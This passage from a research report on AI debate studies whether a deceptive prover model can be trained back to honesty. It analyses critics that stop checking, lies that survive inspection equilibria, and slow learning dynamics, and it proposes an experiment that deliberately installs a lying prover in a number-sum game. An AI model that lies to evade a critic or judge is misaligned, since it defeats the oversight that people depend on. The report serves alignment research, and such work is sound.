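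No prover can do better than guess on a new hard question, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is T/2. A prover that flips a coin to choose its label every time it sees e loses half of those rounds, so its worst-case regret is also T/2 and it counts as optimal. If e comes up in every round, this prover gives T/2 false answers, even though the first verdict revealed the truth. Cooperating debaters use that verdict and make at most one mistake.

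Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperating debaters may be a promising and underexplored way to train, but the theorem is narrower than that. A prover that remembered the verdict on e would also have a worst-case regret of T/2, so opposed debaters can learn the answer, but their objective doesn't require them to. The objective rules out persistent lying, because a prover that always gave the false label on e would lose every round. Cooperation offers little help with a deceptive start, since it assumes that both debaters want the right answer.

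A similar problem arises when an adversary chooses an agent's training levels. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two mazes that look identical to the agent but need different moves. The agent's regret on these mazes stays at 1.0 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9, so an adversary that looks for the highest regret never picks them, and the agent never learns to solve them.

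The proposed remedy is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed on the worst levels and then minimise regret on the rest. In the debate example, the second step would require the prover to learn e, because learning e is the only way it can still reduce its regret.

### When the judge makes mistakes

If the judge wrongly rejects the true label with the binding certificate even once, the keep-or-discard prover in Theorem 9 discards the only combination that can beat an opposing critic.

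A more careful learner also has trouble, because it never sees true labels and can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the judge names the true label for three of the four possible pairs of certificates. If cooperating debaters send random certificates and follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if the judge also names the false label in a random third of rounds, whatever the certificates, it names the true label with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information, and the prover is wrong half the time.

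Wrong verdicts from the judge can also multiply the learner's mistakes. Suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. For every d, there are cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to about k × d mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 5, the proof gives an average of at least 49.75 mistakes. For a learner that normally sees the true labels, k wrong labels add only roughly k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. These bounds apply to cooperating debaters, and the paper has no equivalent for opposed ones.

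### When there are no lies left to catch

Success creates the opposite problem, because the critic can then lose its skill, as Irving and colleagues feared. Once the prover states 1 with the binding certificate, the critic loses whatever it replies, so it no longer gets more reward for opposing than for echoing. If it drifts into echoing, the old lie will work again.

Checking may also use the critic's resources, such as computing time. Economists study this conflict with the inspection game, in which one player may break a rule and the other uses resources to check. In this example, the critic loses 0.05 for each check and earns 1 for each lie it catches. The prover earns 1 for the truth, 1.2 for an undetected lie and 0 for a caught lie.

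The critic gains from checking only if the prover lies more than 5% of the time, and the prover gains from lying only if the critic checks fewer than one answer in six, the catch-rate threshold from the bisection debate. In the only equilibrium, the prover lies 5% of the time and the critic checks one answer in six, so about 4% of all answers are uncaught lies.

This game has no honest equilibrium to recover to, because checking lowers the critic's payoff. If the prover never lied, the critic would do better by not checking, and the prover would then gain by lying. This holds however small the reduction in payoff is. With no reduction, the honest equilibrium exists, but the critic has no incentive to keep checking.

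Harsher penalties don't change the 5% equilibrium rate of lying. If a caught lie earned the prover −1 instead of 0, the critic would check only 9% of answers and the prover would lie just as often. But with the payoffs above, a critic that spots only half the lies it checks would raise the rate to 10%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses inspectors who sometimes miss a violation, and the only equilibrium there also leaves some violations.

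Learning doesn't settle at this equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models large populations whose members copy successful behaviour. In the model, the rates of violation and inspection circle the equilibrium, as play does in Matching Pennies.

The cycles can be very large after a deceptive start. Suppose the prover starts by lying 95% of the time and the critic starts by checking half its answers. A calculation made for this report uses Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations with the payoffs above and equal numbers of provers and critics. In it, lying falls below one answer in 10²⁷ and then climbs back to 96%. The rate stays under 5% for about nine-tenths of each cycle, so a test that ended during that time would appear to show a recovery.

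A real policy would never sample a lie that rare, so whether lying came back would depend on chance. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate small populations in which a behaviour that dies out can't return. When inspectors are scarce, their behaviour changes much faster than the citizens', and the outcome depends on the starting rate of violations. If that rate is above a threshold (5% here), everyone starts inspecting and violations die out, but if it is below the threshold, inspection dies out and violations take over. With a fast critic, a prover that lies in half its answers would therefore tend to become honest, while one that lies in 2% would tend to end up always lying. The result assumes players who only copy and never experiment, but it is a good reason to include mildly deceptive starts in a recovery test.

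### Keeping the critic in practice

One remedy is to plant lies among the answers the critic sees. If more than 5% of the answers are planted lies and the critic can't tell them from the prover's own answers, the critic gains by checking even when the prover is always honest. The critic then keeps checking, so the prover doesn't gain by lying, and the game has an honest equilibrium again.

The clearest evidence that practice matters comes from a language-model game in *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025). One model learns both to answer questions and to act as critic. The critic sees an expert's answer next to the model's and must pick out the expert's. The answering side earns reward when the critic picks wrongly. Half of the critic's training examples come from a replay buffer, a store of all the model's past answers.

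Without the buffer, the critic forgot old tricks and the answering side cycled through them. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually called every comparison a tie. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 35.4%, versus 41.3% with the full method. The reported error margins of about two points come from resampling the test questions, not from repeating the training, so luck in a single run may account for some of the gap.

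Cai and colleagues also found that the signal weakened as answers improved. In an earlier version, the critic judged one answer at a time. Its rewards were noisy, and it could only have guessed if the answers were perfect. Comparing pairs of answers helped, as did letting the critic declare a tie. On the mathematics problems, a tie earned the critic a reward of 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 it could expect from guessing. The full method still oscillated on poetry writing, and it relies on expert answers.

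Researchers had already seen this kind of forgetting in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator makes fake images and a discriminator is trained to spot them. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed that the discriminator's forgetting can stop training from converging. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), a generator can return to old fakes once later updates erase the discriminator's ability to recognise them.

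Self-play has the same weakness. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest opponent can also beat all the earlier ones, which is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. One remedy is fictitious self-play, which trains against an even mixture of all past versions, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that this can waste many games on weak opponents. A prioritised version picks old opponents according to how often the current player beats them.

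*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned a team video game by playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. An old version became less likely to appear each time the current one beat it, but didn't become more likely to appear when it won. Under that rule, a critic would see a lie less often after learning to refute it, and forgetting the refutation wouldn't directly bring the lie back.

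Training against old opponents doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, training against the current policy beat training against saved versions by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points on three measures. The paper attributes this to old versions making mistakes the player has already learned to exploit. But an honest prover gives a critic no mistakes to exploit, unlike the current opponent in a card game, which always makes new ones.

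Freezing a skilled critic would keep it from forgetting, but it would go out of date. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tested this with a critic that advises a language-model agent on its errors. Freezing the critic lowered the agent's final performance in every environment. In a simulated web shop, the frozen critic did well at first but fell behind as the agent's errors became subtler. Although this critic was helping the agent rather than playing against it, a frozen opponent could miss new kinds of lies for the same reason.

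A steady supply of new lies avoids both problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a "sneaky" prover to write convincing wrong solutions and a helpful prover to write correct ones. Verifiers from later rounds were better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. In a recovery test, the sneaky prover would need separate weights from the model being tested, because otherwise its training would keep rewarding that model for the lies it is supposed to stop telling.

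## How the starting point decides the outcome and the time needed

If a critic reliably punishes lies, honesty earns the prover more reward, so a prover that sometimes tells the truth will usually become honest eventually. How long this takes depends on the prover's learning rule and how often it told the truth at the start. If the critic or verifier is learning too, the starting point can also decide whether the prover becomes honest.

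### Recovery time against a fixed opponent

Take a prover with two moves, the truth and a lie, and suppose the truth earns Δ more on average. The prover starts by telling the truth with probability ε. Two common learning rules then behave very differently:

- Multiplicative weights multiplies each move's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of honesty grow at the same rate however small they are.
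- Gradient ascent adjusts a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of honesty, in proportion to how much a small change would raise the average reward. That slope is Δp(1 − p), where p is the current probability of the truth, so a prover that almost never tells the truth barely learns.

Let k be the starting odds against honesty, (1 − ε)/ε. Multiplicative weights takes (ln k)/Δ units of time to reach 50% honesty, while gradient ascent takes (k − 1/k + 2 ln k)/Δ. The table gives this report's own calculations for Δ = ln 2, at which multiplicative weights doubles the odds of honesty in each unit of time. One unit is the number of steps it takes for the learning rates to add up to 1, such as ten steps at a rate of 0.1.

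| Honesty at the start | Multiplicative weights, units to 50% | Gradient ascent, units to 50% | Sampled moves for a 95% chance of trying the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 156 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 14,450 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1.44 million | 3 million |

Each hundredfold drop in the starting probability of honesty adds less than seven units of time under multiplicative weights, but makes gradient ascent take about a hundred times as long. Giving the truth and the lie separate logits halves the gradient ascent times, but they still grow about a hundredfold with each drop.

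Gradient ascent is as slow near full honesty as it is near full deception. After reaching 50% honesty, it needs another 156 units of time to reach 99%, and 1.44 million to reach one lie in a million. An experimenter who stops at 50% therefore observes only half of the recovery.

The last column matters because both formulas assume the prover knows the average payoff of every move, including moves it never tries. Starting from a one-in-a-million chance of telling the truth, multiplicative weights needs 20 units of time according to its formula, but a prover that learns only from its own moves would have to sample about three million moves to be fairly sure of trying the truth once. If ε is 0, neither rule ever recovers.

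Forced exploration helps a deceptive prover become honest. If the prover picks one of its two moves at random in 1% of rounds, it tells the truth on average at least once every 200 rounds, and has a 95% chance of doing so within about 600. Forced exploration is much less effective when the truth is one of thousands of possible moves, because the prover rarely selects it at random.

### A bound that holds against a changing opponent

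The advantage of honesty is rarely constant, since critics change too. Multiplicative weights has a guarantee that covers this case. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, and let regret have its usual meaning, the prover's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed alternative against the same opponents. After T rounds with learning rate η, the prover's regret for not having always told the truth is at most

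ln(1/ε)/η + ηT/8.

The standard proof is short:

1. Give each strategy a weight equal to its starting probability times e^(−η × its total loss so far). The weights add up to 1 at the start.
2. In each round, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where ℓ is the prover's expected loss in that round.
3. After T rounds, the sum is still at least the weight of the truth alone, which is εe^(−ηL), where L is the total loss of always telling the truth.
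4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

With the best choice of η, the bound becomes √(T ln(1/ε)/2). Over 10,000 rounds, that is 152 for a prover that starts out honest 1% of the time and 263 for one that starts out honest one time in a million. If the prover's loss is 0.5 higher for each lie than for the truth, the second prover tells at most 526 lies on average.

The guarantee is useful only if the opponents punish lies. A prover loses nothing by lying to a critic that echoes it, so a prover that always lies has no regret.

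Fast learning can also hinder recovery. Suppose a prover starts 1% honest, and a slow critic takes 100 time units to learn to catch lies. Until then, lying earns 0.2 more than telling the truth. By the time the critic can catch lies, gradient ascent has reduced honesty only to 0.84%, but multiplicative weights has reduced it to about 2 in 100 billion. With exact payoffs, multiplicative weights would still recover sooner, in 35 units compared with 185 for gradient ascent. But a prover that learns from samples would almost certainly never try the truth again. A critic that can already catch lies when training begins avoids this problem.

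### When a subtle lie delays the truth

A third move can make recovery much slower. In softmax policy gradient, each move's logit changes in proportion to the move's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies this rule with three moves that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The example isn't about deception, but the moves could stand for the truth, a subtle lie and a crude lie.

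They compared two similar starts:

| Truth | Subtle lie | Crude lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 94% | Close to the best policy after 100 steps |
| 1% | 5% | 94% | Over 7,000 steps to escape the subtle lie |

In the second start, the subtle lie is five times as common as the truth, so its logit grows faster and it takes over from the crude lie. By then, the prover almost never tells the truth, which would earn only slightly more than what it already does. Any remaining probability on the crude lie makes this worse by pulling the average reward below 0.9, so the subtle lie still earns more than average. Near this point, the truth's logit grows faster than the subtle lie's only if the truth is at least four times as common as the crude lie.

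The reward curve would mislead an experimenter here, because the average reward rises from about 0.15 to about 0.9, close to the maximum of 1, while the prover is still lying almost all the time. The calculation uses exact average rewards, so sampling noise does not contribute to the delay.

Mei and colleagues proved that after t steps, the average reward is at most 5/(c²t) below the best possible, where c is the lowest probability that the best move has had so far. If the prover starts by choosing equally among K moves, c never falls below 1/K. A random start close to uniform gives a similar lower bound, but a deceptive start can make c extremely small.

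However, a uniform start doesn't guarantee fast learning in tasks with many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a task with at most three moves in each situation. Even with exact gradients, the number of updates the learner needs grows faster than exponentially with how far ahead it has to look.

The task is a chain in which the reward for a good move depends on what the learner does later. If learning one of the main links takes time t, learning the link two places further along takes at least about t^1.5. Ignoring constants, if one link takes 1,000 steps, the links two, four and six places further along take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. A long debate has a similar structure, because an honest opening is rewarded only if the prover can defend it in later turns. But Li and colleagues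 designed their chain to be as hard as possible, and a typical debate may be much easier.

Li and colleagues contrast this with natural policy gradient, which corrects for the way small probabilities slow learning. For a table of separate logits, natural policy gradient is equivalent to multiplicative weights. The number of steps it needs doesn't depend on the number of situations, and they suggest that this helps explain why related methods such as PPO do better in practice.

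### Attempts to speed up the escape

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many moves. Mei and colleagues proved that training with this bonus converges exponentially fast, but to a policy that still gives every move some probability. In the two-move example, a bonus with weight τ leaves the prover lying with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)). With Δ = ln 2, this probability is 0.1% for τ = 0.1 and 33% for τ = 1.

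The bonus doesn't remove the slow start either. If the prover starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, it needs about 510,000 units to reach 50% honesty with τ = 0.1, compared with 1.44 million without the bonus. To remove the remaining lies, Mei and colleagues suggest switching the bonus off once the best move becomes the most likely one.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes another method, which targets the effect of the crude lie. It gives more weight to moves that do better than average, especially unlikely ones, and less weight to rare moves that do worse. In the extreme version, the learner ignores every move that does worse than average. The method escapes much faster from the start that took policy gradient over 7,000 steps.

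For the extreme version, they prove an escape bound of

(4K/(Δε₀)) × ln(π(lie)/π(truth)),

where K is the number of moves, Δ is the advantage of the truth over the dominant lie, ε₀ is the starting probability of everything except that lie, and π is the starting policy. The bound gives the time until the truth becomes as likely as the lie or the policy leaves the region that the proof covers. It also requires the truth to have at least a 1/K share of ε₀.

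Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the starting ratio of lie to truth, but the factor of 1/ε₀ can matter as much. With only two moves, ε₀ is the starting probability of the truth, so the bound is still in the millions when that probability is one in a million. The method has no advantage over policy gradient in the two-move case because there is no crude lie to ignore.

They also tested deliberately bad starts on MNIST. They first trained a network to give the same digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for the correct digit and 0 otherwise. Each setting had 100 runs, with ten random seeds for each of the ten digits. The final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under ordinary policy gradient, but stayed flat under the new method.

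This is close to a recovery test, since the researchers installed the wrong behaviour first and then tried to train it away. But the reward came from true labels, so the network had no opponent and no judge to fool. A network that always answers "3" is also right about one time in ten, whereas a deceptive prover might be wrong every time.

The new method can also preserve bad behaviour. In a counterexample from the same paper, a network must play a risky move with the same probability in two equally common situations. The move earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, so the best policy is never to play it. Ordinary policy gradient learns this policy. The extreme version of the new method settles at playing the move one time in eleven, because it leaves out the direct evidence of the large loss. If the risky move were a lie that usually fails badly, this training would leave the prover lying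 9% of the time.

### Average play and final play

As Matching Pennies illustrated, the average of all the policies during training can approach an equilibrium even when the final policy doesn't. In two-player zero-sum games, the average always does so if both players use no-regret rules, which make regret per round shrink towards zero. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains that the players' combined regret controls how fast their average strategies approach an equilibrium. The combined exploitability of the two averages is at most the players' combined regret divided by the number of rounds. If both players use multiplicative weights and start with a one-in-a-million chance of making the right move, the earlier bound gives a combined exploitability of at most 0.053 after 10,000 rounds.

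Developers usually deploy the final policy, though. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their behaviour, so to deploy the average policy they would have to store many versions and pick one at random for each question. After a deceptive start, some of those versions would be deceptive. In the two-move example, multiplicative weights starting with a one-in-a-million probability of honesty lies for the equivalent of about 20 units of time before it becomes honest. The average policy over 200 units would therefore still lie about 10% of the time, even though the final policy would be almost perfectly honest.

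In other games, the average is better than the final policy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that under their learning rules, current play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and nobody randomises in it. Their model is continuous, and the cycles can grow when players learn in discrete steps instead. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary multiplicative weights moves outwards in zero-sum games until the players almost never use some of their moves. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for players who learn from sampled moves.

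In a simplified version of Matching Pennies, let x and y measure how far each player leans towards heads. At each step, x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x. Each player responds to the other's previous position, so the pair overshoots the equilibrium at x = y = 0. The squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step, and after 1,000 steps the distance is 145 times its starting value.

In optimistic methods, each player corrects for this by assuming that the opponent's latest change will continue. The player replaces the opponent's current position with twice that position minus the previous one. The distance then shrinks to about 0.6% of its starting value over the same 1,000 steps.

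Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in a broad class of zero-sum problems from any start that gives every move some probability, provided the learning rate is small and constant. This covers deceptive starts, but the proof guarantees only eventual convergence and doesn't bound how long it takes.

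The time needed can be extremely long. Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied games with a single equilibrium in which every move has positive probability, the smallest being δ. From uniform play, this time grows roughly like e^(1/δ). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for δ = 0.1 and 485 million for δ = 0.05. The players get stuck where some moves have become very rare, because the correction that pulls them inwards is weakest there.

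An experimenter who measures only the distance to the known honest strategy could overlook a policy that opponents can hardly exploit. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that in some games the strategies stay far from the equilibrium throughout a long run. Yet in games with two moves per player, exploitability must become small at some point in the run, and the lowest value reached in T rounds falls roughly as 1/√T.

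### Whether the honest equilibrium holds its players

In a strict equilibrium, every player has a single best response, so changing strategy alone would lower their payoff. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020) proves that under a large family of no-regret rules, an equilibrium that isn't strict can't be both stable (play that starts nearby stays nearby) and attracting (play that starts nearby moves towards it). *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends this to players who see only noisy or sampled payoffs. It finds that in games without special ties between payoffs, an equilibrium is stable if and only if it is strict.

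Honest equilibria are often not strict. In the repeated debate of Lechner and colleagues, all of the critic's replies to an honest prover earn the same payoff, so the critic can drift into echoing. Planting lies for the critic to find breaks this tie, and small disturbances on either side then tend to correct themselves.

### Debate algorithms that search for the best reply

Real arguments come in too many forms for a player to keep a probability for each. In two papers on debate, each player instead has an oracle that searches all possible arguments and returns the best reply to the opponent's past play.

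Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* that an exact oracle isn't enough for efficient learning in general. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, a player can keep its regret over T rounds to around √(T ln N), where N is the number of arguments. If every argument is a string of 1,000 bits, ln N is only about 693.

They tested the idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Both debaters and the judge were copies of GPT-3.5, and only the debaters could see the passage. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. The researchers added noise to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters' choice of words more random, or did both. With both, the judge chose the right answer more often than in debates without noise (p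 = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the result is barely significant and they compared three variants. They also assigned the sides and trained no model, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise helps a model that starts out deceptive become honest.

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that a small, unknown set of r strategies gives higher payoffs than the rest, whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm starts with one arbitrary strategy and repeatedly queries the oracle for better ones. Every strategy it adds belongs to the set of r. The player's regret then depends on r rather than on the total number of strategies, even under a strict measure based on how much the player would have gained by replacing each strategy with another.

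Unlike multiplicative weights and gradient ascent, this algorithm can recover from a start that gives the truth zero probability, because the oracle can return a strategy that the player has never tried. A language model acting as its own oracle might fail to suggest an honest argument, even when honesty would win, if it had learned to avoid such arguments.

The assumption about the good set also limits what the result means for honesty. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the good strategies as grammatical sentences, but a fluent lie is grammatical too. Applying the theorem to truth-telling requires assuming that every true argument beats every lie whatever the critic does, and that assumption fails with an echoing critic.

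Lechner and colleagues point out that in both models the debaters never have to learn how the judge behaves. Both models also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct.

### Starting points in signalling games

When two players must learn to communicate, their starting point can decide where they end up. David Lewis's signalling game is the simplest example. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both earn 1 if the act fits the state. The signals have no meaning at first. The players can end up in a signalling system, where each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly, or in pooling, where the sender uses one signal for several states.

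The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that signalling systems can emerge through replicator dynamics, according to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023). Replicator dynamics is a model of evolution in which strategies spread when they earn more than average, and it is the continuous version of multiplicative weights. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) reports that in the game with two states, two signals and two acts, large populations that mix at random always end in a signalling system.

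In larger games, the players can end up with signals that only partly identify the state. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the sender uses signal A for states 1 and 2 and either B or C for state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after A, and chooses act 3 after B or C. They succeed two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third without communication.

The sender and receiver could do better by reserving C for state 2, but neither can start the change alone. If the sender uses C for state 2, the receiver wrongly chooses act 3. If the receiver chooses act 2 after C, that act is wrong whenever the sender used C for state 3. This situation is called partial pooling.

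*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) reports that replicator dynamics in signalling games can end in inefficient states like this from a set of starting points with positive measure, so a randomly chosen start has some chance, possibly small, of leading to one. As a remedy, researchers have proposed adding mutation, a steady supply of random strategies. Mutation keeps unused meanings in circulation, which gives the players more chances to find a better code but also prevents them from ever settling completely.

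### The share of starts that end in silence

A small change to the one-bit channel allows an exact calculation of how many starts fail. The game and the numbers below are original.

Suppose the verifier loses c for reading a message and gains 1 for a correct answer. It guesses 1 if it reads token 1, 0 if it reads anything else, and at random if it doesn't read. Let a be the probability that the prover sends the proof when x = 1, and v the probability that the verifier reads.

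Reading raises the verifier's accuracy from 1/2 to 1/2 + a/2, so it pays only if a is above 2c. Sending the proof helps the prover only when the verifier reads, so its average advantage is v/2. Both players follow replicator dynamics at the same speed. When a starts below 2c, the prover is learning to send proofs while the verifier is losing interest in reading. They reach the honest equilibrium only if the verifier starts with

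v > 1 − (a/2c)^(2c) × ((1 − a)/(1 − 2c))^(1 − 2c).

Otherwise, the verifier stops reading before proofs become common enough to be worth the cost, and the prover stops improving.

| | Reading costs 0.05 | Reading costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of random starts that end in silence | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| Reading rate needed if the prover starts with a = 1% | 13% | 80% |
| Reading rate needed if the prover starts with a = 1 in a million | 65% | 99.8% |

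Here a random start means that a and v are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With the lower reading cost, 99.5% of runs from random starts become honest. But a prover that begins by sending one proof in a million would recover only if the verifier was already reading about two-thirds of its messages. Success from random starts can therefore be a very poor guide to success from a deceptive start.

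Theorem 4 of Anil and colleagues has no such region of failure, because their game has no penalty for reading and the verifier adjusts much faster than the prover.

A little exploration by the verifier removes the bad region. If the verifier always reads at least 1% of messages, the prover always has some incentive to send the proof, and every start with a > 0 recovers. With a reading cost of 0.05, a prover that starts by sending the proof one time in a million takes at most about 2,300 units of time to reach 10%, the rate at which the verifier breaks even on reading. The forced reading lowers the verifier's payoff by only 0.0005 per message. Exploration by the prover is less efficient, since the prover would have to send the proof more than 10% of the time to keep reading worthwhile for the verifier.

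### Conflicting interests and different learning rules

The players in Lewis's game want the same thing, but in games where the players' interests conflict, an honest equilibrium may not exist. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) describes a game with three equally likely states, 0, 1 and 2. The receiver wants its decision to match the state, while the sender wants the decision to be γ higher than the state. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one that player wants.

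Suppose the state is 0 and the receiver believes every report. The sender's loss is γ² if it reports honestly and (1 − γ)² if it claims that the state is 1. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if γ is at most 0.5. A similar calculation shows that when γ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the sender can still reveal whether the state is 0, but can't credibly distinguish 1 from 2.

An equilibrium without communication exists for every γ, even when the players' interests match perfectly. In this equilibrium, the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always chooses 1. When γ is at most 0.5, the game also has an honest equilibrium, and the starting point can decide which of the two the players reach. Above 0.5, a sender that stays dishonest is following its incentives, and no starting point would produce lasting full honesty.

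Whether a given start recovers can depend on the learning rule. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (2016) compares replicator dynamics with players who move towards their best response to current play. In some games the two rules lead to the same equilibrium from every start, but in others they do so only from some starts.

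## How to install a known deceiver and measure recovery

Whether a liar recovers can depend on how often it was honest at the start, which critic it faces and how it learns, so a recovery test has to control all three. The eight-number sum game is small enough to make that possible. A prover claims a total and splits it between two halves of the list, a critic picks the half to check, and after three splits the judge looks at a single number. The design and calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

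### Computing the lie and teaching it

Each number is a digit from 0 to 9. The prover earns 1 for an accepted truth, 1.2 for an accepted lie and nothing for a rejected claim.

Against a critic that names halves at random, the best lie succeeds seven times in eight and earns 1.05 on average, slightly more than telling the truth earns.

A trained critic's choices may depend on everything it sees, so a program has to work backwards from the judge's check through every possible game to find the best lie against it. There are 73 possible totals, the three splits can be made in at most 37, 19 and 10 ways, and the critic has two possible replies to each split. That makes at most 4.1 million games per list of numbers, which a computer can search exactly. Against a critic that never errs, the prover's best response is the truth, so the experimenter has to compute the lie against a weaker critic.

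Many lies do equally well against the random critic, and the installed liar should choose among them at random. If it always overstated the last number by 1, the critic could catch it by always naming the right-hand half, and a judge that learns could subtract 1 from every claim, without either learning to check anything. The false digit should also stay between 0 and 9, because a claim of 10 would be an obvious lie.

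The experimenter then records many games played by this scripted liar and trains the prover to predict its moves. This also teaches the prover to add, because the liar splits a half correctly whenever the critic has missed the error.

To mix in honesty at a rate of 0.0001, 0.01 or 0.1, the experimenter replaces that share of the recorded games with fully honest ones. Replacing individual moves at the same rate would give a very different policy. The prover makes four moves per game, so at a rate of 0.01 per move, only one game in 100 million would be fully honest.

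A rate of 0 needs more care because a network with a softmax output gives every move some probability, even one it never saw in training. The experimenter should therefore measure how likely the prover is to state the true total. One extra set of runs should prevent the prover from stating the true total. Those provers can't recover, so any apparent recovery would mean that the measurements were wrong.

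### Two checks before the first run

After rebuilding the image debate in 2026, the experimenters recommended checking that the best policy without an opponent is deceptive. If honesty already earns the most reward without an opponent, a change towards honesty is weak evidence of the critic's effect.

In the sum game, the experimenter can remove the critic and let the prover choose which half the judge follows. A liar can then lead the judge to a true number every time and earn 1.2, so lying is the best policy. Without the bonus of 0.2, lying and honesty would tie at 1 and the check would fail. Training an honest prover in this version is also useful, because if it never learns to lie, the training method may be too weak to find better strategies, and a deceptive prover might fail to recover for the same reason.

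Their second recommendation is to train a learning judge on exactly the quantity the experimenter wants. Here that is the true total, so the judge should give a probability to each of the 73 possible totals, and the prover's reward should depend on the probability the judge gave the total it claimed. The image judge that instead rated whether a claim was correct probably failed by rejecting nearly everything. A deceptive start makes that failure more likely because almost every claim is false.

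The main runs should keep the fixed judge, which follows a rule and can't be fooled about the number it checks. A learning judge is a useful second condition, and the experimenter can vary how badly it starts. *FR* (2022) describes a way to do this in a text game where one network selects words from a beer review and a second uses them to predict a rating. The second network first trains on only the opening sentence, which usually describes the beer's appearance and so is uninformative about its aroma or taste. The number of training passes sets how strongly the network relies on that sentence. A judge in the sum game could similarly begin by learning to guess the total from the first number alone.

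### Starting policies to compare

A prover with random weights differs from the installed liar in more than honesty, because it can't add and doesn't know how to play. The liar might become honest sooner than the random prover simply because it already knows the right total. Separating these effects takes several starts:

| Starting prover | Training before the game | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Shows what ordinary training achieves |
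| Skilled | Learns to add, but not what to claim | Separates skill from deception |
| Honest | Imitates a truthful prover | Tests whether honesty lasts |
| Deceptive, four rates | Imitates the liar, with honest games mixed in | Tests recovery |
| Deceptive, truth blocked | Imitates the liar | Checks the measurements |

The skilled start borrows from the pretraining used by Anil and colleagues, the closest precedent for changing the starting prover among the prover-verifier experiments covered here. They gave the prover an extra output and trained it to solve the task using that output, which made the verifier less likely to ignore the prover's first messages. In FindThePlus, 100 steps of this pretraining brought the prover to about 80% accuracy and made the later game training considerably faster. It made no difference on the one-bit channel, probably because the task is so simple.

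Anil and colleagues found that pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made performance worse. They suspect neural collapse, in which a network trained for a long time comes to represent all examples of a class almost identically, but they didn't investigate. Their pretraining taught useful knowledge, so the result isn't direct evidence about recovery from lying, but it does show that the length of pretraining can affect performance. If an installed liar recovers slowly, the cause could be the amount of imitation rather than what it imitated. To separate the two, all the pretrained starts should get the same number of pretraining steps, and the comparison should be repeated with shorter and longer pretraining.

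Another control tests whether lying is unusually hard to unlearn. The honest prover can train in the game without a critic, where lying earns more reward. The difference in reward should be similar for both provers, and each should start out equally unlikely to try the other behavior. If the honest prover then takes as long to start lying as the liar takes to stop, the delay is a general feature of trained habits, not specific to lying.

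### Critics and training budgets

The prover should meet at least four critics:

- a frozen critic that always finds the false half
- an untrained critic that learns
- a deceptive critic that learns, but starts by steering the judge away from false numbers
- a frozen critic that chooses at random.

Lying pays against the last one, so a prover that becomes honest there isn't following its reward.

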